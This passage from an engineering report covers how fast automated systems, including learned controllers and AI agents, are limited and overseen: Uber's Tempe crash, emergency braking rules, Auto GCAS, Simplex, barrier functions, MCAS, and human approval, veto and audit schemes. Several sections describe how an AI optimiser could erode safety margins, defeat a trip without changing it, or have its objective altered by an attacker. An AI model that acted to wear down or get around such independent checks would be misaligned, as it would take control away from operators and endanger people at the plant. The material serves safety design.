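On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

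| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 45 | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | Classified her as "other", partly in the lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and suppressed its response |
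| 0.2 | 41 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Lost control to the operator, who turned the wheel |

Uber called the one-second pause action suppression. It applied in any emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or building up braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it had added the pause because it was concerned about false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

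That was a legitimate worry for a system still in development, but the pause was badly designed. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began, so she lost a warning that might have let her use that second to respond. When the pause ended, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash within its limits. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. The NTSB found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

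The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how the one-second pause affected the impact. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Constant braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But the system also limited how fast braking could build up, so it needed more than a second to reach that level. Within both limits, the car would still have hit her at over 30 mph even without the pause.

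The system lost more time earlier because of how it handled evidence. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been and could no longer detect that she was moving across the road. A sequential test works because S accumulates, but this design kept resetting its equivalent of S to zero. The system first classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, three seconds after detecting her. The car was then about 50 metres away and, by the same rough arithmetic, could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either braking limit.

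Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, without fully replacing them. After the crash, it restored them and changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to allow maximum braking to reduce the severity of a crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone. The pause before braking was one of several failures, but it relied on her to act within a second even though the system did not alert her.

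### Automatic emergency braking

The same choice arises in ordinary cars when automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an obstacle. To stop before a stationary object, a car has to start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before it would reach the object at its current speed, where v is that speed and a is the car's deceleration. With a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, this is 1 second at 50 km/h and 2 seconds at 100 km/h. Two seconds from an obstacle, a driver who is about to change lanes can look just like one who has not noticed it. A system that must avoid crashes at higher speeds therefore has to act on weaker evidence.

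That engineering problem is behind a long dispute in the United States over FMVSS 127, a safety standard issued in May 2024 by the road safety regulator, NHTSA. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, list its main requirements. New cars and light trucks must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

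NHTSA forecast that the better systems required by the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The main carmakers' association petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, but the agency made only small changes in November 2024. The association's president said the decision would endlessly frustrate drivers and do little for safety. The association went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February.

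On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA explains in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It also asked for data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

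In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes a statement from a safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group found the decision especially confusing because the government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. If NHTSA's forecast is right, a later deadline will lead to more deaths, although the standard's benefit would build up only as new cars replaced old ones. The forecast can't by itself settle whether to delay the deadline, because it depends on systems meeting the standard without braking falsely too often.

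According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking magazine's report on the delay, the regulator has been investigating certain Freightliner heavy trucks since May 2023 after 18 complaints that they braked with no obstacle in the road. Some stopped completely in a travel lane. Truck drivers have also told regulators about braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend. The 18 complaints don't give a rate of false braking, because they don't show how many trucks braked falsely without a complaint or how far the fleet drove. But they do show that L_false includes danger as well as annoyance, because a truck stopped in moving traffic is not in a safe state and the driver behind may have no time to stop.

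### Waiting until the last instant

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the fighter when it is about to fly into the ground. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and prompts the pilot to pull away. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot.

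Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first includes never making the aircraft lose controlled flight. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would have good reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Acting later can therefore prevent more crashes overall, even though a threshold based on the harm of each error seems to favor acting earlier, since a crash is far worse than an unwanted climb. Suppose an early-acting version prevented 95% of crashes but led one pilot in ten to disable it, while a later-acting version prevented 90% and everyone left it on. The early version would prevent only 85.5% of crashes across the fleet.

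The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, says the recovery starts "at the last instant". Engineers can calculate that instant because the recovery is always the same manoeuvre. For example, an F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. Gravity offsets about 1 g of a 5-g pull, and the remaining 4 g bends the aircraft's path upwards in a curve with a radius of about 1,000 metres. The aircraft loses about 140 metres during the pull before it levels out. If it needs a second to roll upright first, it loses about 240 metres in total, so the recovery has to begin 2.4 seconds before the aircraft would hit level ground. Real systems also need a margin for errors in the map and the predicted path.

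Waiting that long has almost no drawback as long as the margin is right, and it provides very good evidence that the pilot is not going to pull up, because a pilot who intended to would nearly always have done so already. AFRL's list of the usual reasons for not pulling up includes disorientation, fixation on a target and loss of consciousness from high g-forces, and none of the reasons listed is a decision to keep descending.

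The engineers also had unusually good test data for setting the margin. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* records more than 2,000 automatic recoveries during a 2010 test project. The team later adjusted the path predictions, recovery manoeuvres, height buffers and pilot interface to protect against more crashes with fewer nuisance activations. Moving the threshold reduces either failures to act or nuisance activations but increases the other, while better prediction can reduce both.

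The Air Force introduced the system on F-16s in late 2014. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reported four confirmed saves by September 2016, including that of an unconscious pilot. The Air Force began fitting the system to the F-35 in 2019, and about a year later Asia Times reported no saves on the F-35A, the Air Force's version. The lack of saves is little evidence of whether the system works, because ground collisions are rare and it acts only when one is imminent.

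Acting late also makes it easier to count the lives a machine has saved. An aircraft that recovers at the last moment with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed otherwise. When a defibrillator treats a fast rhythm after one second, it may have saved a life, or the rhythm may have been about to stop on its own. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* warns against counting every appropriate treatment as a death prevented. A machine that acts early can record many apparent successes that were unnecessary interventions.

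### Deciding how long to wait

A delay is useful only if something could happen during it that would change the decision, and if the action would still work afterwards. Slower abnormal heart rhythms often end by themselves within a minute, and a pilot can pull up before the machine acts. In the Tempe crash, the one-second delay took up most of the last 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was already too close to stop within its braking limits.

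A designer can put numbers on this. Suppose a delay would prevent a share s of false actions but give up a share d of the protection against real hazards. It is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × s × L_false > p × d × L_miss

In the base-rate example, 9% of alarms are real. If a missed hazard is 20 times as bad as a false trip, a delay that prevents 90% of the false actions is worthwhile as long as it gives up less than about 45% of the protection. If a missed hazard is 200 times as bad, the limit is about 4.5%. These percentages are illustrative. The designer of a real system has to estimate s and d, and replaying recorded events with different delays is a good way to start.

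The machine can also take a milder action, such as a warning or light braking. These have a much smaller L_false than an emergency stop, so weaker evidence is enough to justify them. Auto GCAS prompts the pilot before it takes over, and FMVSS 127 requires a collision warning as well as braking. Uber's system had this backwards, because it gave its alert and slowed gently only when a crash was already unavoidable. If early warnings are constant, people learn to ignore them, but a mistaken warning does not leave a truck stationary in traffic as a mistaken emergency stop can.

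Learned detectors add a problem that the fixed rules in these cases mostly avoid. The threshold for acting is a probability, and a neural network's confidence score is not necessarily one. A score of 0.9 may correspond to a real hazard nine times in ten or only once in ten. Engineers can check this by comparing past scores with what happened, but checking a low threshold takes a lot of data. If the machine should act at a probability of 1%, they would need about 1,000 alarms near that threshold to see ten real hazards.

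The check may also stop being valid when a plant moves the detector. If the plant installed the detector from the base-rate example on a second line where the hazard was ten times rarer, the share of correct actions would fall from 9% to about 1%, even with the same software. Acting at the first line's threshold might then cause more harm than it prevented, so the engineers should recalculate the threshold before they connect the detector to anything that can act.

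## Limiting what the fast system can do

Good settings and well-placed thresholds make wrong commands rarer, but a fast controller will still give some. Hazardous plants therefore add a safety layer, a separate and simpler system that can block or override the controller. The safety layer has to work even when nobody foresaw why the controller would be wrong.

### Why the optimiser should not guarantee safety

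The best results an optimiser can find are often close to a limit, as in the refinery that gained 1 or 2% by running a unit near its maximum. If the same program also checks whether the process is safe, a single error in its model, such as overestimating the safety margin at a dangerous setting, can cause it both to move towards that setting and to fail to intervene. Searching thousands of settings makes this more likely, because the one the model rates best is often one whose danger it has underestimated.

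Koelemij also notes that an attacker who altered an optimiser's data or objective could make it use up a plant's safety margin through many small, individually plausible changes. This risk strengthens Koelemij's case for keeping trips outside the AI's control.

A hypothetical example shows how much independence matters. Suppose a controller causes one dangerous deviation a year, and a separate trip fails to stop one in 100 of them. Harm then occurs about once a century. But suppose the controller and the trip share a thermometer, and one deviation in ten happens because it reads too low. The trip can't detect those cases, so harm occurs about once every nine years. Making the rest of the trip ten times more reliable would extend this only to about ten years, whereas giving the trip its own thermometer could prevent most of the harm.

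The AI's model of the process may well be better than the simple rule that triggers a trip. A plant can use that model by letting the AI request an earlier shutdown, provided that the AI can't prevent or delay one. This will cause some extra false trips.

### Placing an independent trip

A trip has to act early enough for the equipment to take effect. In this illustrative case, a reactor must stay at or below 180°C and a fault heats it by 2°C per second. Switching to emergency cooling takes 3 seconds, and the reactor gains a further 5°C before the cooling wins. The highest acceptable trip point is:

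limit − (heating rate × switching time) − further rise = 180 − (2 × 3) − 5 = 169°C

If the trip acts at 169°C, the reactor reaches 175°C by the time the cooling comes on and peaks at 180°C. That leaves no margin for instrument error, so a thermometer that might read 2°C low would require a trip point of 167°C.

Suppose an optimiser now raises the normal running temperature from 160 to 167°C because the reaction yields more there. With the trip still set at 169°C, the temperature takes 1 second to reach it during a fault, down from 4.5. The trip still protects the reactor, but the ordinary controller has far less time to correct a disturbance first, so the plant depends on the trip more often. If the trip fails one time in 100 and demands on it rise from one a year to ten, the expected failure rate rises from once a century to once a decade.

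False trips also increase. If the thermometer's random error has a standard deviation of 1°C, about 2% of readings will be above 169°C when the reactor is at 167°C. With one independent reading per second, the plant would trip falsely about every 44 seconds. This would put pressure on managers to raise the trip point, but a trip at 173°C would let the reactor reach 184°C.

An optimiser can also defeat a trip without changing it. If a higher feed rate makes the fault heat the reactor by 3°C per second, the trip at 169°C allows a peak of at least 183°C. The plant therefore needs fixed limits on every setting that the trip calculation depends on. For example, a rule that normal running must leave at least 4 seconds of slack would cap the optimiser at 161°C. The plant would then lose most of the extra yield, and it should weigh that loss openly rather than let the optimiser avoid it by reducing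 the safety margin.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

A trip normally ends the run, which is little use to a drone in flight. The Simplex design, one form of what engineers call run-time assurance, keeps the process going under a simpler controller that they have verified in advance. It works as follows:

1. The learned controller normally runs the process, while the simpler controller receives the same measurements and stays ready.
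2. Before a command takes effect, a monitor calculates every state the process could reach by the next check.
3. If the simpler controller could recover from all of those states, the monitor passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, the monitor hands control to the simpler controller, which brings the process back well inside the safe region.
5. The learned controller regains control only after the margin has recovered, so that control doesn't switch rapidly back and forth.

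The safety argument depends on the monitor and the simpler controller, so engineers can retrain the learned controller without verifying the whole system again. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a version that Musau and colleagues built around a controller trained by reinforcement learning. This version predicts the states the system could reach over a short period and switches to a safety controller if any of them look unsafe. The F-16's ground collision system has a similar structure, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller and one fixed recovery manoeuvre as the backup.

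The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup controller. For example, a drone flying towards a wall at 6 metres per second needs 4.5 metres to stop if its backup controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared. If the switch takes 0.2 seconds, the drone covers another 1.2 metres first, for a total of 5.7. But the learned controller might accelerate at 4 metres per second squared during those 0.2 seconds. The drone would then reach 6.8 metres per second and need about 7.1 metres in all, so a monitor designed for a steady speed would switch about 1.4 metres too late.

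For an unstable process, the region from which a backup can recover may be very small. In the earlier MAST-U example, a controller with a 5-millisecond delay had to respond before the plasma was 10.5 millimetres off centre. If switching controllers added 1 millisecond, the handover would have to start before the plasma was about 6.7 millimetres off centre. A monitor that switches this early will often interrupt a learned controller that was about to correct the error itself, which reduces the benefit of using a learned controller.

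The backup also has to be dependable. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, a system in which foundation models (large AI models trained on very broad data) generate fallback plans while a robot is running. FORTRESS treats a plan as safe if it is not close to a known failure. This may help a robot in a situation nobody planned for, but Simplex needs the backup to be the most dependable component, and engineers can't fully verify this one.

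### Changing a command as little as possible

A control barrier function allows a gentler kind of intervention. Engineers define a quantity h that measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the set of safe states, zero at the edge and negative outside. A filter between the controller and the equipment then permits only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is how fast the margin changes and γ is a positive constant. The margin is allowed to shrink quickly when h is large, but not at all at the edge, where h is zero. Even if the controller always uses the full allowance, the margin follows h₀e^(−γt), where h₀ is its starting value, and so approaches zero without reaching it. The filter picks the permitted command closest to what the controller requested.

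For a reactor with a 180°C limit, h can be 180 minus the temperature. If γ is 0.2 per second, for example, the heating rate is limited to 0.2 × (180 − temperature). The table shows what happens if the controller's command stays at 2°C per second.

| Temperature | Fastest heating allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 160°C | 4°C per second | Request passes unchanged |
| 170°C | 2°C per second | Request passes unchanged |
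| 175°C | 1°C per second | Filter halves the heating rate |
| 180°C | 0°C per second | Filter stops the heating |

This works only if the heater responds immediately. With a 3-second delay, the same filter would let the reactor reach about 181°C, because each correction would arrive too late. Engineers have to build the delay into h, for instance by using the predicted peak temperature instead of the current one. They also need equipment strong enough to carry out the commands that the inequality requires.

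### Testing a barrier function on a robot

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, June 2026) applies this idea to a robot arm working near a person. Here h is the smallest predicted distance between the robot and the person during an emergency stop, minus a required 25 centimetres. The prediction includes the person's measured acceleration. With γ set to 9.65 per second, a predicted distance 10 centimetres above the required 25 may shrink by at most 0.97 metres per second.

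The team compared a standard speed-and-separation module, which limits the robot's speed using the distance formula described earlier, with two controllers that used the barrier function. None of the three was a learned controller, though a filter of this kind can also act on a learned controller's output. In simulation, each ran for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, against the same recording of human movement.

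| | Standard module | Barrier filter, free to leave the path | Barrier controller, slows and stays near the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Path points reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Average speed factor (1 = full speed) | 0.15 | Not applicable | 0.81 |

The filter that was free to leave the path completed the most laps but missed over a third of its points and swung into the operator's workspace. If every lap has the same number of points, the other barrier controller reached more points in total, equivalent to about 733 full laps compared with 625 for the filter.

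The comparison with the standard module is less clear. The path-following barrier controller completed 19 times as many laps as the module, but its average speed factor was only about five times as high, so speed alone doesn't explain the gap. The module's total of 41 laps also depends on how close the recorded person stayed to the robot. The gap could be much smaller in a cell where people only occasionally come near.

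The tests on the real robot compared only the two barrier controllers. The path-following controller had an average error of 1.1 centimetres, compared with 2.3 for the other. However, h sometimes became negative during its run, meaning the predicted distance had fallen below the required minimum, and at some of those moments the robot was still moving towards the person. Parma and colleagues explain that the margin fell too quickly for the robot to reverse within its acceleration limits, and suggest requiring a larger distance to allow for errors in estimating human movement.

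The paper concludes that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but the real test shows that this depends heavily on good measurements and a robot that can respond in time. The computer also has to find a command every 2 milliseconds. When it failed to do so, in 0.0004% of cycles or about once every eight minutes, it repeated the previous command. One repeat moves a robot travelling at 1 metre per second by only 2 millimetres, but several in a row could matter. A robot like this still needs a separate protective stop that doesn't rely on the filter's camera or computer.

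The team tuned the controller with an automatic search, which chose parameters such as γ to keep the robot fast while reducing tracking errors and safety violations. That is reasonable in research, but in a plant it would let an optimiser influence how early the safety filter intervenes, so a safety engineer should set such values and lock them.

### Slowing the model down

Some designers accept a slower AI so that there is time to check its commands. Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze, of the nuclear company Transmutex, presented such a design at the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California in July 2026. The summary of their talk, *Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems* (2026), draws on work at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and at nuclear fuel facilities. The model runs much more slowly than the machine reacts, and software simulates every action it proposes. A deterministic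 safety layer, which always gives the same answer to the same input, must then approve the action before it reaches the plant.

This design gives up most of the advantage of speed. If the model proposed an action every 30 seconds (an invented figure), the reactor fault described above could start from 160°C and trip the plant before the model's next turn. Conventional controllers and interlocks would have to handle anything that fast. Tuning would also slow down, since 200 adjustments would take 100 minutes instead of 20 seconds at ten a second. The design suits a process whose best settings drift over hours, but it is too slow to hold a plasma in place.

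Slowing the model also leaves more time for conditions to change between a proposal and its release. Koelemij warns that a decision that is correct in principle can become unsafe if it rests on stale data, so the safety layer should check the plant's state again at release.

The simulation step is weaker if the model learned in the same simulator. The DIII-D network, for example, misplaced the X-point by far more on the real machine than in simulation, so a check in the simulator would miss most of an error like that. The deterministic layer therefore has to provide the main protection. Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze report no results for the design, such as how often the layer rejects an action or how much the slower pace reduces performance.

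### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A learned controller is least dependable in conditions unlike its training data, so engineers also try to detect those conditions and reduce the controller's authority when they occur. This is called out-of-distribution detection. A common method measures how far a new reading x lies from the average of the training data, allowing for how the measurements normally vary together:

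d² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here m is the average, S is the covariance matrix, which records how the measurements vary together, and d is the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a reactor's temperature and pressure usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, d is about 1.5, which is unremarkable. If the temperature is 1.5 above and the pressure 1.5 below, d is about 6.7. Separate limits on temperature and pressure would allow both cases, but this measure flags the second as very unusual. That combination might indicate a leak or a faulty gauge.

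Other detectors use a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data. A large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

Hodge and colleagues warn against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". In one of their examples, a robot has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may trigger the detector even though its colour has no bearing on the task. If the system stopped for every such difference, it would produce false trips and operators would learn to distrust it.

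The opposite error, in which an input resembles the training data but still leads to a wrong command, is more dangerous. It can happen because the controller never learned that case properly or because the important difference is small. For example, a car might fail to recognise a road sign that was in its training data, even though the image would look familiar. Detectors are least reliable in these cases. It is also hard to test detectors on them, because dangerous examples are scarce and expensive to collect.

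Detection also takes time. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer report the worst-case time. A detector that needs 50 milliseconds is fast enough for a reactor that heats by 2°C per second but too slow for a plasma that is lost in 10 milliseconds.

An alarm from such a detector is a good reason to hand control to a simpler controller. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, so it should never be grounds for relaxing a trip or widening the fast controller's limits.

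### One sensor and repeated authority

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) shows what can happen when a fast system has too few limits, although it contained no AI. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle passed a threshold in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

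The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one. Pilots could stop or reverse its action with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again 5 seconds later. Each activation could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, but nothing limited the total, so any movement the pilots didn't reverse added up.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which drew on the preliminary accident reports, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each movement but did not fully reverse the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a similar failure on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 killed 157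 people. That crew appears to have used the cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to apply constant force to the control column. The flight data suggest that the motor was later reconnected and that MCAS then acted again.

Boeing had relied on pilots as the safeguard. It classified an unintended activation as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed crews would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. Its hazard assessment allowed pilots 3 seconds to respond correctly. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, as quoted by CBS News, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an activation in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic".

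In the simulator tests behind its classification, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the failed sensor. On the real flights, that sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response. The fault that triggered MCAS also made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong, so they were not an independent safeguard.

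On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same sensor fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. But the next crew did not recover, so this safeguard is too unreliable for a system that can act again every few seconds.

Boeing's redesign limits MCAS in ways that would also suit a learned controller. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, which would have blocked it on both accident flights. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it can never move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the column. Two sensors can't show which reading is wrong, but MCAS can stay off when they disagree because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A plasma controller or a drone's flight controller can't switch off in the same way, so it would need a third sensor to identify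 the faulty one, or a backup that works without either reading.

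## Deciding what people authorise, watch and take over

Boeing originally relied on pilots to react correctly to MCAS within 3 seconds, but its redesign relies far more on limits that engineers set beforehand. Anyone who approves a fast system has to make a similar choice about when a person decides. A person can approve each action, hold a veto for a fixed time, supervise and take over when something goes wrong, or authorise limits in advance and let the machine act within them.

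### Four roles and the time each needs

| Role | Time it needs | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A full review before every action | Any mistake the reviewer can recognise from the evidence shown |
| Holding a veto | Enough to notice and object before the action goes ahead | Mistakes that look wrong at a glance |
| Supervising and taking over | Enough to notice, understand and regain control before harm is certain | Visible deviations, including ones nobody planned for |
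| Authorising action limits | Days or weeks beforehand, none during operation | Whole classes of dangerous action that somebody foresaw |

Approval takes the most time. If a proper review lasts 2 minutes on average, one operator can handle at most 30 proposals an hour, and delays build up well before that. When proposals arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from proposal to decision:

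W = 1/(μ − λ)

μ is the number of reviews the operator can complete per hour, and λ is the number of proposals that arrive per hour. With 15 proposals an hour, the average is 4 minutes. With 27, it is 20 minutes, which was all the time available in the earlier example of an overheating reactor. A controller sending ten commands a second would need at least 1,200 such operators.

If the operator does nothing, an action that needs approval does not happen, but one that is only open to veto goes ahead. A veto therefore suits actions where delay is the greater danger, such as shutting a unit down. Approval is better for actions such as restarting the unit, where acting too soon is more dangerous than waiting.

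A veto also helps little if people can't use it in time. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a driving-simulator study in which a car's emergency braking came on when there was no reason to brake. Drivers could override it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so, although half of the group had received the kind of explanation found in a car's manual.

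Supervisors watch the process as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that they should not have to monitor an AI system in detail, because a system that needs constant correction should be replaced or reconfigured. He also describes interventions milder than a full takeover, such as pausing the automation, controlling part of the process by hand for a while, or temporarily changing one threshold. The system then returns to normal by itself, so nobody has to remember to switch it back.

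A plant operator who distrusts a gauge might cap the feed rate for an hour. In hazardous work, the system should lift the cap only after someone confirms that the gauge has been repaired, because it may still be faulty when the hour is up.

### The dispute over approval

One reason to keep a person in the loop for active control, as CISA wants for industrial equipment, is that people and machines tend to make different mistakes. Another is that a person may recognise a danger that nobody listed beforehand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the second reason to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Nobody can list every sequence of steps an agent might take, so testing before use can't cover every failure. They conclude that someone has to judge the agent's actions while it is running.

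The opposing view is that approval at machine speed is only a formality. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) writes about AI that builds, defends and attacks software. He argues that when a machine acts in seconds, a human approval step is a bottleneck, and that people will remove it. He would instead have an accountable person set limits in advance, which he calls an action envelope. The envelope contains actions that people can reverse before the harm becomes intolerable. The machine takes these actions at full speed, and people audit a sample of them afterwards. Any other action waits for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it.

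Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this diagnosis. They describe approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because an agent keeps asking for permission. One of their remedies is a written limit on what an agent may do without asking. But they expect more than Ghanem does from a person during operation, provided that designers and employers support that person's attention and skill.

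Approval adds protection only if the reviewer catches the machine's own mistakes. Ghanem measures this with a ratio:

ρ = (miss rate on the machine's own errors) / (miss rate on errors planted independently)

Suppose 1% of a machine's proposals are wrong and the reviewer misses 10% of planted errors. If the reviewer and the machine fail independently, ρ is 1 and 0.1% of proposals are errors that get through. But a reviewer who reads the machine's recommendation first may adopt its assumptions. If this raises the miss rate on the machine's errors to 50%, ρ is 5 and 0.5% of proposals are errors that get through. These figures are invented, and Ghanem presents the effect of reading order as a hypothesis with indirect support. He recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which takes little effort.

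Limits set in advance cover only the problems people foresaw, so audits have to find the remaining mistakes while people can still undo them. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 1% are wrong, and an auditor checks 100 of them and recognises 90% of the errors among those. The audit has about a 60% chance of finding at least one error on the first day, and about a 93% chance by the end of the third. By then the machine has made about 30 errors, which is acceptable only if people can reverse them days later.

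Ghanem predicts that at high volume a sampled audit will catch more errors than approval of every action. That isn't guaranteed. In the example, the auditor finds an average of 0.9 errors out of the day's ten, so a tired approver would do worse only by missing more than 91% of them. The audit's real advantage is that finding one error can lead to a tighter limit, which prevents every later error of the same kind.

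### Actions that nobody can undo

Reversibility is the hardest part of this scheme to apply to hazardous work. Ghanem acknowledges that physical systems often can't reverse an action and need separate treatment. For example, a controller that can restore an earlier feed rate still can't recover gas it has vented.

Some irreversible actions also have to be fast. An emergency shutdown may ruin a batch of chemicals, but it should not have to wait for someone to approve it. Ghanem's detailed criteria let a machine take an urgent, irreversible action if an independent check can verify it. A shutdown system with its own thermometer meets that condition, but a learned controller that checks its own work does not.

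The table applies this reasoning to an illustrative reactor.

| Action | Time to decide | Result of a mistake | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust coolant flow by up to 5% | 1 second | Reversed within seconds | Set the limits beforehand and audit a sample |
| Shut down at high temperature | A few seconds | A lost batch | Set the trip point beforehand |
| Move to a planned shutdown because a pump is wearing out | 15 minutes | Lost production | Veto |
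| Raise the normal running temperature | Hours | A smaller safety margin | Approve |
| Restart after a trip | Hours | The same fault again | Approve once someone has found the cause |
| Widen the machine's action limits | Days | Every later action is affected | The accountable owner decides |

Here one machine operates under several human roles at once, so a rule that there must always be "a human in the loop" is too vague to design from. The last row matters most. Ghanem would never let a machine change its own limits, and an operator under pressure to raise output shouldn't change them alone either.

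### How long a takeover takes

The best measurements of how quickly people take over from a machine come from studies of cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the warning, or from the start of the hazard if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average times for 520 conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The drivers in the slowest condition had a 60-second countdown and saw no need to hurry.

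The team's statistical model separates the effect of each condition. The baseline is an urgent situation with an audible alert and a driver who is looking at something else but has free hands. Each other row changes one condition.

| Condition | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| Vibrating alert as well as sound | 1.80 seconds |
| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 seconds |
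| No audible alert | 2.66 seconds |
| Device in the driver's hand | 2.71 seconds |
| No urgency | 3.43 seconds |

The effects multiply in this model, so a driver with a phone in hand and other traffic around would take about 3.3 seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers roughly 90 metres in that time.

Designers can't set a time limit from averages, because the slowest drivers cause the crashes. Suppose individual takeover times have a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation half as large, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 6% of drivers would then need more than 5 seconds, and one in a thousand would need more than 10. The real tail is probably worse, because the averages leave out drivers who never reacted, and nearly all the studies used simulators, with only five in real cars. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide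 how much time is safe.

People who take over quickly may also do it badly. Several of the studies found that drivers who had little time braked or steered dangerously hard.

Other simulator studies suggest that supervision itself slows people down. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising a car that steered and controlled its own speed reacted to hazards later, and closer to a collision, than when they drove manually. The 32 drivers in the study of false braking also met a bend that the automation could not handle. None of them stayed in their lane, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. Their steering reaction times were between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, which is reasonable compared with most published takeover times.

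### Watching without acting

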